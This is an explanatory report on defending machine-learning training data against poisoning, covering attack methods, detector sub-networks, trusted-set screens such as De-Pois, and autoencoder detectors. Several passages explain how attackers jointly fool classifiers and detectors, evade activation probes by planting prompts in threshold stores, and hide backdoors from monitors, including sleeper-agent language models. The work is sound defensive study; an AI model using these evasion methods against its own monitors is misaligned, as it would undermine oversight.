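# Screening Data for Poison with Detector Networks and Model Ensembles

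## What a data screen is and what it has to catch

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters samples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model goes wrong in a way that suits the attacker. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the earliest known case dates from 2006 and involved software that generates signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, image classifiers and language models. One family of defences uses a data screen, which is a model or group of models that examines each incoming sample and decides whether it may be used for training. The model being trained is called the learner.

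Suppose a company retrains an image classifier every few months on pictures from the web. It probably starts from a public collection such as LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses of images with their captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them, and by then an address may serve something else, because whoever buys an expired domain can put any picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked ten such collections and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the collection. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. They knew of no real attack on a collection of this size at the time.

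Their remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of every image along with its address, and six of the ten collections adopted it. A hash can detect a picture that changed after the curators listed it, but not one that an attacker had already doctored when they found it. A screen has to catch the second kind.

### Four kinds of tampering

The crudest method changes an image's label and leaves the image alone, so that a handwritten 7 enters the training set as a 3. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly flipped labels in training sets of 8,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), then trained three simple classifiers on the result. With a fifth of the labels wrong, logistic regression's accuracy on the digits fell from 90% to 83%, while a random forest's fell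 by less than one percentage point. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm with the same number of flips. But the damage tends to show up in an ordinary accuracy test, and every flipped sample has a label that contradicts its content, which a screen can look for.

Altering the images is another way to lower overall accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Chiang and colleagues slightly changed every training image in CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in ten classes) and kept all the labels correct. A standard network trained on the altered set reached 6.25% accuracy instead of 94.56%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When they altered only part of the data, the network did about as well as it would have without the altered images. A screen helps little in either case, because the first has no clean data to let through, and removing the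 poison in the second gains almost nothing. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, the reviewers doubted that an attacker could often control so large a share of data from the open web, and they left open whether attacks on overall accuracy threaten deep networks in practice.

Attacks on a single input need far less. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method in which the attacker never touches a label. The attacker picks a target *t*, say one particular photograph of a dog, which the learner should mistake for a fish, and a base image *b*, an ordinary photograph of a fish. The poison *p* is then the solution of

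$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

Here *f* gives the vector that a trained network computes for an image in one of its last layers. These vectors make up the network's feature space, in which similar images lie close together. The first term pulls the poison towards the dog in feature space, the second keeps its pixels close to the fish, and β sets the balance between them. A human labeller sees a fish and labels it as one, which makes this a clean-label poison. When the learner trains on it, the boundary between the classes shifts to put the poison on the fish side, and the network then classifies the nearby dog as a fish too.

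In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ready-made network, using about 1,800 images of dogs and fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and one poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other images dropped by 0.2 points. That setting favours the attacker, because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and so was bound to fit the poison. When they retrained the whole network, they needed around 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Still, an accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal either attack. People do little better. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a trial in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image and leave its label intact.

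A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch. In *BadNets* (2017), the researchers pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto traffic signs in the training images and relabelled the stop signs among them as speed limits. The resulting model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits, while its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to that of a clean model. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Khan and Abusaqer found similar results with a white square of three by three pixels. Their models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of the triggered images to the attacker's chosen class, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

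Both of those backdoors rely on false labels, so checking labels against content could in principle expose them. Newer ones don't need false labels. Han and colleagues tested four backdoors in which the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, 1% of the training set in all. With no defence, the trained models assigned about 90% or more of triggered test images to the attacker's class.

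### Poisoned samples and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an already trained model gets it wrong. It affects only the model's answer to that input, whereas a poisoned sample changes the model itself and causes harm later, on inputs that the attacker may never touch. Poisoning therefore suits attackers who cannot alter the inputs they want the model to get wrong. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to reject a competitor's mail. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages but can send messages of its own that end up in the filter's training data. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data to plant an association with a trigger, and to later inputs to show the trigger.

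Poisons and adversarial examples are made in similar ways. Fowl and colleagues made their poisons by running a standard adversarial attack against a fixed network trained on clean data and using the output as training images. They argue that the attack adds real features of another class to an image, so training on it with its true label resembles training on mislabelled data. When they relabelled each image with the class the fixed network predicted, a new network trained on the images did almost as well as one trained on clean images. For the same reason, tools that detect one kind of tampering often work on the other.

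The difference nearly disappears in a system that keeps learning from its inputs. NIST describes detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks and retrain on operating data to keep up with drift, so an attacker can gradually feed in false sensor readings until a real attack looks normal. Learning can also happen with every batch of inputs. Under test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights on each unlabelled batch before answering, for instance to make its predictions more confident. An attacker who slips adversarial examples into a batch can change the answers that other users get.

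How dangerous this is depends on what the attacker knows. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier work assumed too strong an attacker. Under more realistic limits, they found adapting models more robust than that work had suggested. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) kept to similar limits in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*. Their attacker knows the model's original published weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. The attack still made the model give the attacker's chosen label to about 90% of the inputs that carried a trigger, while predictions on all other inputs looked normal.

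When a system learns from the inputs it answers, each input is both a query and a training sample, and one gate has to screen it for both uses. The gate works without labels and must decide quickly. Unlike a screen on stored data, it can let the system answer an input without training on it.

### Where the screen stands

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, sort defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. A screen can stand at any of these points. Before training it can take its time and look at the whole dataset. During training it can also watch how the learner responds to each sample, which ties it to that learner. After training it filters live inputs for triggers and adversarial examples. Defences that inspect a finished model for backdoors, or repair it, are a separate matter. The designs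 in use are these:

- A detector sub-network is a small network attached to a layer of the main model, and it outputs the probability that someone has tampered with the input.
- A separate model learns from a trusted set, meaning samples that people have verified, and then judges the rest.
- A comparison in feature space flags samples that lie close to known poisons, or among neighbours with a different label.
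- Several models vote on each sample.
- Many models each train on a separate part of the data, so that a poisoned sample can influence only a few of them.
- A language model reads each sample of text and judges whether it belongs in the training data.

This report calls a screen "model-based" if models do the screening. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for methods that need full access to the model under attack, and calls methods that look only at the dataset "data-based". Its detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and it flags images that it rebuilds badly. The paper classes this detector as data-based, but it is model-based in this report's sense.

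### Four measures on one table

Han and colleagues planted 500 clean-label poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ran a screen, SAGE, that compares every image with 22 verified ones. Averaged over 20 runs and rounded, the counts for one of their attacks were:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Clean | 417 | 49,083 | 49,500 |
| Total | 897 | 49,103 | 50,000 |

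The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Some papers divide by the amount of clean data instead, which matters at high rates. If 20% of the whole training set is poisoned, those papers would report a rate of 25%.

The catch rate is the share of poisoned samples that the screen flags, here 480 of 500, or 96%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 417 of 49,500, or 0.8%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 480 of 897, or 54%. It falls as poison gets rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. Papers do not always distinguish these measures clearly. Han and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the clean share of the removed images, which is 46% here, and a reader who mistook that for the false alarm rate would overestimate the false alarm rate more than fiftyfold.

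The attack success rate is how often the attacker succeeds after the learner has trained on the data the screen let through. For a targeted attack, it is the share of trials in which the model gives the chosen image the attacker's label. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class. In this experiment, the rate fell from 95% without a screen to 5% with one, which is one success in 20 trials.

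This last measure does not always track the others. A rival defence, EPIC, which drops samples during training, also brought the attack's success rate down to 5%, but it removed about 20,000 images and caught only 60 of the 500 poisons, a catch rate of 12% and a false alarm rate of 41%. The learner's accuracy on ordinary images was 95% with no defence, 90% after SAGE and 88% after EPIC, so SAGE also reduced accuracy more than the loss of 417 clean images would lead one to expect. A good result on one kind of attack need not carry over to another. After SAGE, the four clean-label backdoors still had success rates between 13% and 46%.

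### What a builder has to settle first

The attacks a screen has to catch depend on who can insert data. Someone who buys an expired domain controls the images hosted there but not their captions. A dishonest annotator controls labels, and a user of an adaptive service controls only their own queries. The attacks also depend on whether these people can find out that a screen exists, because an attacker who knows about it will design the poison to get past it.

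How much poison attackers can insert depends partly on price, as the expired domains show, and how much they need varies just as widely. One image was enough in Shafahi and colleagues' easiest setting, and a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. A screen with a 96% catch rate would still miss a one-image attack one time in twenty-five.

Whether a screen is worth building depends on the attacker's purpose. NIST notes that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in routine performance monitoring, which takes far fewer resources than a screen but finds the damage only after training. Targeted poisons and backdoors don't show up this way, so they are the main reason to screen.

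Some defences need verified clean data. Han and colleagues list earlier ones that assume anything from 100 to 10,000 clean images. They also cite tests by Zeng and colleagues, in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of the five performed worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100. Since inspectors miss most clean-label poisons, a builder who plans to rely on a trusted set needs to know how each sample in it was verified.

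## Attaching a detector sub-network to the model

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) introduced the detector sub-network, a small branch of the main model built to catch adversarial examples given to a finished image classifier. Metzen and colleagues did not test it on poisoned training data, but it is a natural candidate for screening that data because attackers often make poisons with the tools used to make adversarial examples, as Fowl and colleagues did. The branch also takes little compute to run, since the main model has already computed most of what it needs.

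### Building the branch

The recipe has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues used a 32-layer network that classified 91.3% of the test images correctly.
2. Pick one attack and use it to make an altered copy of every training image. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1, which gives a balanced set twice the size of the old one.
3. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
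4. Connect a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's layers and train it to tell originals from copies.

Training in the last step minimises the cross-entropy between the branch's output *p* and the label *y*:

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

This loss is small when *p* is close to the right label and grows very large as *p* approaches the wrong one. Because the classifier is frozen, adding the branch does not change its predictions, so the only drawback on ordinary inputs is false alarms.

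Everything the branch knows about tampering comes from the attack in step 2. Metzen and colleagues compared three. The "Fast" attack moves every pixel value by a fixed amount ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss *J*:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, ε is between 1 and 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The "Iterative" attack takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the direction at each one. DeepFool estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, moves the image towards it, and stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer, so it tends to alter the image very little. Iterative and DeepFool each have two versions. The ℓ∞ version measures distortion by the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 version by the straight-line distance between the original and altered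 images.

### Choosing the layer

A detector branch receives only the activations of the layer it is attached to. Early layers still hold something close to raw pixels, while late layers have discarded much of the fine detail and kept mainly what determines the class. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues got the best results from a middle layer against the Fast and Iterative attacks, and from a later layer against DeepFool. They explain that at the middle layer, the network has already extracted abstract features but still keeps the full spatial resolution.

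Other studies have found different layers to be best. *Unity is strength* (2021) compared detectors that score an image at each hidden layer. Middle layers again did best against the Fast attack, but the last layer did best against the Iterative one, and the best layer for DeepFool varied with the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), the deepest layers separated altered images from clean ones most clearly. A builder therefore has to try several layers, and the one that works best on a known attack may not suit the next. A review, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), concluded that detecting different attacks would require several detectors.

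Newer designs avoid choosing a single layer by reading several at once. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) takes features from four stages of a frozen classifier, compresses each into a vector of 128 numbers, and passes the vectors to a small graph network. The network also measures how similar the vectors are to one another, so a mismatch between early and late stages can itself indicate tampering.

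### Accuracy on the attack used in training

Metzen and colleagues tested the branch on equal numbers of original images and altered copies, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the branch was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against every attack that cut it below 10%.

They then tested larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using a different ready-made classifier. Detection accuracy was at least 85% for every attack except the ℓ2 Iterative attack at its smallest distortion, where the branch did no better than guessing. This failure seems to have come from the training rather than the attack, because a second branch, trained on the same attack at three times the distortion, detected the faint version with 78% accuracy.

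A detector that does well on a balanced test can have low precision on real data, where poisons are rare. A branch that misclassifies 10% of originals and 10% of copies is 90% accurate on a balanced test. If it screened the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons among them, at the same error rates, it would flag 450 poisons and 4,950 clean images, a precision of 8%.

### Accuracy on other attacks

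The people running a screen don't know in advance which attack they will face, so Metzen and colleagues also tested each ImageNet detector branch on the attacks it had not been trained on. Each row below represents one branch.

| Trained on | Tested on Fast | Iterative ℓ∞ | Iterative ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
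| Iterative ℓ2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool ℓ2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The branch trained on the Fast attack had an accuracy of 0.89 on that attack and 0.61 on ℓ2 DeepFool. The drop in accuracy understates the drop in detection, because half of each test set consists of the same clean images. To score 0.89 on the Fast attack, the branch must have passed at least 78% of the clean images, so it caught between about 22% and 44% of the DeepFool images.

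Branches trained on DeepFool did far better, with no score below 0.81. DeepFool is not always the best attack to train on, though. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool branches carried over poorly to other attacks, and branches trained on the Iterative attack carried over best. On both datasets, a branch worked best on attacks similar to the one it was trained on, and it handled a new attack better if that attack was easier to detect than its training attack, rather than harder.

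The same asymmetry appears within a single attack. A branch trained on small distortions usually recognises large ones, while a branch trained on large distortions often misses small ones. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the branch learns to detect images that have moved slightly away from ordinary data, towards a nearby class boundary. If that is right, a larger distortion moves an image further in the same direction, so a branch that detects the small shift will also detect the large one. A branch trained only on large shifts can place its boundary anywhere in the wide gap between originals and distorted copies, so it may classify a slightly shifted image as clean. It therefore makes sense to train on the smallest distortion that still fools the classifier, and to check that training has worked, given what happened with the faintest ImageNet attack.

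Training on more than one attack may widen the coverage. In *Discerning the Chaos*, Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024) started from the classifier's weights, retrained them to separate altered images from clean ones, froze the result and added three trainable layers. They trained on two attacks plus two kinds of random noise. On a set of face photographs, a detector trained on the Fast attack and DeepFool recognised 95% of images from an iterative attack not used in training and 84% from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. It also labelled about 8% of the clean photographs as altered. On another face dataset it recognised over 99.9% of images from three unseen attacks, but all three were close relatives of the two it had trained on. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, which covers detector sub-networks among many other defences,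 Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) concluded that each defence tends to work against particular attacks and none against all.

### Attackers who can see the detector

In the tests so far the attacker knew the classifier but not the branch. Metzen and colleagues also tried an informed attacker who has both networks and can compute which changes to an image will fool them together. This attacker tries to increase

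$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x, 1)$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the true class, and the second is the branch's loss on the answer "altered". Increasing both makes the classifier mislabel the input and the branch miss the alteration, and σ sets the weight on each term. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 on CIFAR-10, tiny changes (ε = 1) lowered the branch's accuracy to near chance and the classifier's to below 30%.

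They responded by hardening the branch, which means training it against an attacker who keeps adapting to it. Instead of preparing the altered copies in advance, they altered each image in every training batch with probability one half, using an informed attack on the current branch and a random value of σ. Training this way could have cycled without settling, but they found that it stabilized without much tuning. The hardened branch was more than 70% accurate for every value of σ.

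That is a real gain, though 70% on a balanced test still leaves many errors. That same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) completely defeated the design with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

Recent results show how much a detector's performance depends on hardening. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked a simple detector that reads the classifier's activations (the numbers its layers compute), and on CIFAR-10 98% of the successful adversarial examples got past it. They then trained a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is hardened by training on images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier itself. It flags an input when it assigns low probability to the class the classifier chose. With a false alarm rate of about 5%, it let through 57% of the adversarial examples. Without the hardening, 99.8%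 got through.

Hardening the verifier against ℓ∞ attacks did not protect it well against another type of distortion. An ℓ2 attack got past it 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only 38% on STL-10.

The graph detector looks much sturdier than the simple activation detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked it and the classifier jointly and reported its AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random altered image higher than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). A version trained from scratch reached 0.840 without any hardening, whereas the simple activation detector fell to 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from the detectors or from the attacks. The attack on the graph detector always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. The graph detector was not tested against other weights, although Metzen and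 colleagues had found that the weight makes a great difference. Even so, the graph detector classified only 67% of images correctly at a fixed threshold.

### When the learner trains on its inputs

Metzen and colleagues could freeze the classifier because it had finished learning, but a learner that updates itself on the samples the branch lets through keeps changing the features the branch takes as input. Moving a detector to a different classifier is the extreme case. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this with the graph detector without adapting it, its AUC fell to 0.299, so it tended to score clean images as more suspicious than altered ones. Adapting it to the new classifier raised the AUC to 0.877 but required running the old classifier as well. When only 1% of the data was available for adaptation, training a detector from scratch worked better than adapting the old one.

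An ordinary update changes a model less than replacing it does, and the best measurements of how updates affect an attached detector come from language models. The detector there is usually a linear probe, a single-layer classifier that reads the model's activations. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) read one or several layers as the model writes and average their scores over neighbouring words, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in various ways. Fine-tuning cut a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, while storing the weights at lower precision did so in only 1% to 3%.

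In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) got a more encouraging result. Probes for harmful requests, trained on four base models, performed almost the same on the chat and reasoning models derived from them, with AUC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is consistent with Duan's results, because Tsatsos trained on the XSTest prompt set, and Duan's probe trained on the same set was the most robust of four. It had a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe for personal information. How well a branch works after an update therefore depends on what it is trained to detect, and nobody has measured this for poisoned samples.

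A detector's false alarm rate can rise after a model update even when its AUC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and reached 15% in the worst case, while no AUC moved by more than 0.006. The update had shifted all the scores together, which preserved their ranking but pushed more harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. A data screen with this problem would throw away a growing share of good data.

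Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts solved the problem, but it let attackers evade the probe by planting harmful prompts in the store. When Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts to a store of 1,000, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score. Ten planted prompts with very high scores therefore raise it to their level, and nearly all other harmful prompts score below it.

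A simpler way to avoid these problems is to have the branch read a frozen copy of the model instead of the learner itself, so that poison in the learner cannot shift the features. Each sample then needs a second pass through a network, which loses much of the saving in compute. The copy also slowly goes out of date as the data change, and new data are the reason for retraining in the first place. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, found that handling inputs unlike the training data remained difficult. Even small changes can cause failures, and *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how ordinary typos break a probe that had an AUC of 99.8% on clean text.

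Missed poison also does more damage than it would to a finished classifier, because many continual learners store old samples and train on them again at each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a stored poisoned sample harms the model repeatedly. An attacker can also watch how the learner develops and choose each new poison accordingly, a threat that *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims to model.

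The branch sees only the image, so it cannot detect a flipped label. Metzen and colleagues trained it on faint noise spread over the whole image, whereas the yellow square in *BadNets* is a large change in one spot. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, damaged continual learners with standard image corruptions, without any access to the model. The branch would need such examples in its training, as in Jain and colleagues' detector, which recognised 94% of images with a type of noise it had not seen. Metzen and colleagues' original training method is better suited to the poison of Shafahi and colleagues, since a fish that looks like a dog to the network is close to an adversarial example with the right label.

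### When the main model may already be poisoned

Step 2 of the recipe labels every original training image as clean. If some of them are already poisoned, the branch learns to treat that poison as normal. The branch also takes its features from a model trained on the same images, so a builder who suspects the existing data should not train the branch on it.

A detector can sometimes predict when a poisoned model will misbehave. In a 2024 post, Anthropic described linear probes on "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probes predicted the misbehaviour with an AUC above 99%. The researchers built them without using any knowledge of the trigger, from general question-and-answer pairs, such as one in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes or no.

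Those researchers had not tried to hide the backdoor from a probe. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that read activations reached an AUC above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but did worse on a more complex, context-dependent trigger. The same paper cites earlier work in which attackers who controlled the training defeated such detectors by adding a penalty whenever the activations for triggered and clean inputs were easy to tell apart.

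A probe can also miss a backdoor that was trained without any such penalty. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that a short Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. Through the middle and later layers, language probes still classified the text as English, although the signal that would cause the switch was already there. A probe for French misses this signal because the model carries it in a part of its feature space that it does not use to distinguish languages. Someone who knew the trigger could train a better probe, but a developer guarding against an unknown backdoor would not know it.

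### Where the design fits

The branch suits a builder who has full access to an unpoisoned model, can keep that model or a copy of it frozen, and mainly expects images altered by adversarial-example attacks. Training the branch requires only clean images and code for a few attacks, not examples of real poison. The builder should train it on several attacks at small distortions, harden it, and measure its false alarms again after every change to the model it is attached to.

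A detector sub-network is a poor choice against flipped labels. It is also a poor choice as the only defence when attackers can obtain both it and the model, because more than half of the attacks got past even a hardened verifier on all three datasets. Builders without access to the model's internals need a detector that works from the images alone, such as *FeatureLens* (2025), which computes 51 numbers from each image and passes them to a simple classifier.

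## Training a separate model on trusted data

A detector sub-network takes its input from the learner's layers, so updates to the learner can disrupt it and a poisoned learner can mislead it. A separate model avoids both problems because the builder trains it on a trusted set and it screens incoming samples without access to the learner. The difficulty is then obtaining a trusted set that is large enough to learn from and free of poison.

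One option is to train an ordinary classifier on samples verified as clean or poisoned. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, did this for the images that automated pipelines gather from the web to train large vision models. They passed each image through ImageBind, a ready-made network, and trained four standard classifiers on the resulting feature vectors, using between 10% and 50% of the data. In tests with three attacks and 176,200 images, a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two groups, did best. It also did best on two face datasets that differed from the training data. But the support vector machine has the same weakness as the detector branch, which is that it learns particular attacks. Gupta and Passerone handle a new attack by adding another detector, which requires examples of that attack.

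The other option is a model that learns only what clean data look like and flags whatever does not fit.

### How De-Pois works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a screen of this second kind in *De-Pois*. It requires no knowledge of the attack or the learner's design, and it works for both classification and regression, where the learner predicts a number such as a house price. They enlarged the trusted set with synthetic samples, trained a model to score how well a sample fits the enlarged set, and chose a score below which to reject samples.

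By default the trusted set is 20% of the data, or 10,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues considered a small trusted set far from enough to train on directly, so they used it to train a conditional generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks that compete. The generator *G* turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. Both also receive a class label, so the builder can ask for an image of a particular class. The two networks push the following quantity in opposite directions:

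$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x \mid y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z \mid y))\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is a trusted image, *y* is a label and *z* is a list of 100 random numbers. The discriminator raises the quantity by distinguishing real images from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Generators of this kind often produce images with little variety, especially when they have few examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third network, the authenticator, an image classifier that predicts the class of each generated image. Its error feeds back into the training of the other two networks. A common measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the feature vectors of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. For synthetic CIFAR-10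 images, the authenticator reduced this distance from 51.0 to 15.2, compared with 2.1 for real images. The builder then generates images until the enlarged set is as big as the incoming dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means adding 40,000 synthetic images to 10,000 real ones.

The second step trains another generative network on the enlarged set. This one is a Wasserstein network, whose discriminator gives each image a score with no fixed range instead of a probability. The discriminator learns to minimise

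$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[D(\tilde{x} \mid y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x \mid y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x} \mid y) \rVert_2 - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

The first two terms reward the discriminator for giving low scores to the new generator's images (*x̃*) and high scores to images from the enlarged set (*x*). The third term penalises it if the score changes too steeply or too gently at points *x̂* sampled between the two groups, which keeps training stable. When training ends, the builder discards the generator and keeps the discriminator as the screen.

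Chen and colleagues call this discriminator the mimic model. It takes an image together with its label and scores how well the pair fits the clean data. Because the label is part of the input, this screen can in principle catch flipped labels, unlike the detector branch. They describe the method as comparing the mimic model's predictions with the learner's, which is misleading because the mimic model doesn't predict classes and the learner plays no part in the screening.

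### Choosing the threshold

The third step uses the enlarged set again. Chen and colleagues ran it through the mimic model and found that the scores nearly followed a normal distribution. They could then place the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean, without any examples of poison. For CIFAR-10 the mean was −0.5726 and the standard deviation 0.2109, and they used a *z* of −1.96:

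$$-0.5726 + (-1.96 \times 0.2109) = -0.986$$

De-Pois rejects any sample that scores below a threshold. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so the threshold has to be recalculated for every new screen. It was −0.986 in one case and 0.683 on the house-price data.

The paper gives the significance level as 5%, but its *z* of −1.96 cuts off only the lowest 2.5% of a normal distribution. That value gives a 5% level only when a test also rejects the top 2.5%, and De-Pois rejects only low scores. A 5% level would therefore need a *z* of −1.645, which would raise the threshold from −0.986 to −0.920. This makes De-Pois more lenient than a test at the stated level. If clean CIFAR-10 images score like the enlarged set, it will wrongly reject about 1,250 out of 50,000 instead of 2,500, and it will let through any poison that scores between −0.986 and −0.920.

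That condition matters because four-fifths of the images used to set the threshold are synthetic. Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 12,000 clean images and 12,000 clean-label poisons, and found it close to the best one they could have chosen with full knowledge of both groups.

### Accuracy and running cost

Chen and colleagues compared De-Pois with defences designed for each type of attack. The table shows the accuracy of De-Pois and the best competing defence when the trusted set is 20% of the data and there is one poisoned sample for every five clean ones. Chen and colleagues call this a poisoning rate of 20% because they divide by the clean data, but the poisoned samples make up 17% of the total.

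| Attack | Data | De-Pois | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted clean-label poison | CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.909 (Deep k-NN) |
| Poison made by a generative network | CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.636 (certified defense) |
| Flipped labels | Fourclass, 862 points in two dimensions | 0.929 | 0.840 (Sever) |
| Altered regression data | House Pricing, 1,460 houses | 0.838 | 0.886 (DUTI) |

De-Pois won two of the comparisons and lost two, each by four or five points. Its main advantage is that one screen covers all four attacks, whereas Deep k-NN, for example, defends against clean-label poison. A screen that let everything through would score 0.83 on such a mix, so the accuracies are less impressive than they look. None of the four attacks was designed to get past De-Pois.

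Screening is much faster than training. The mimic model scored 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.108 seconds, so all 50,000 would take five or six seconds. On a GeForce GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card from 2016, producing synthetic images took 544 seconds per 500 images, and training the mimic model took 654 seconds per 500. If those times grow in proportion to the data, preparing a screen for all of CIFAR-10 would take about 12 hours for the synthetic images and 18 for the mimic model. Newer hardware would cut this considerably, but a learner whose data drift will still need a new screen from time to time, trained with new trusted samples.

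### Flagging what an autoencoder rebuilds badly

An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, is a simpler way to learn what clean data look like. Because it is trained only on clean images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar content badly.

Liezenga and colleagues used this idea in AutoDetect, which screens training images for object detectors, the models that find and classify each object in a picture. The backdoor attack pastes a small coloured patch into some of the images and changes their labels. A typical patch in their tests measured 25 by 25 pixels in a 320-by-320 image, or 0.6% of the area. Averaging the error over the whole image would hide such a small patch, so AutoDetect slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the image one pixel at a time, computes the average error at each position and keeps the largest.

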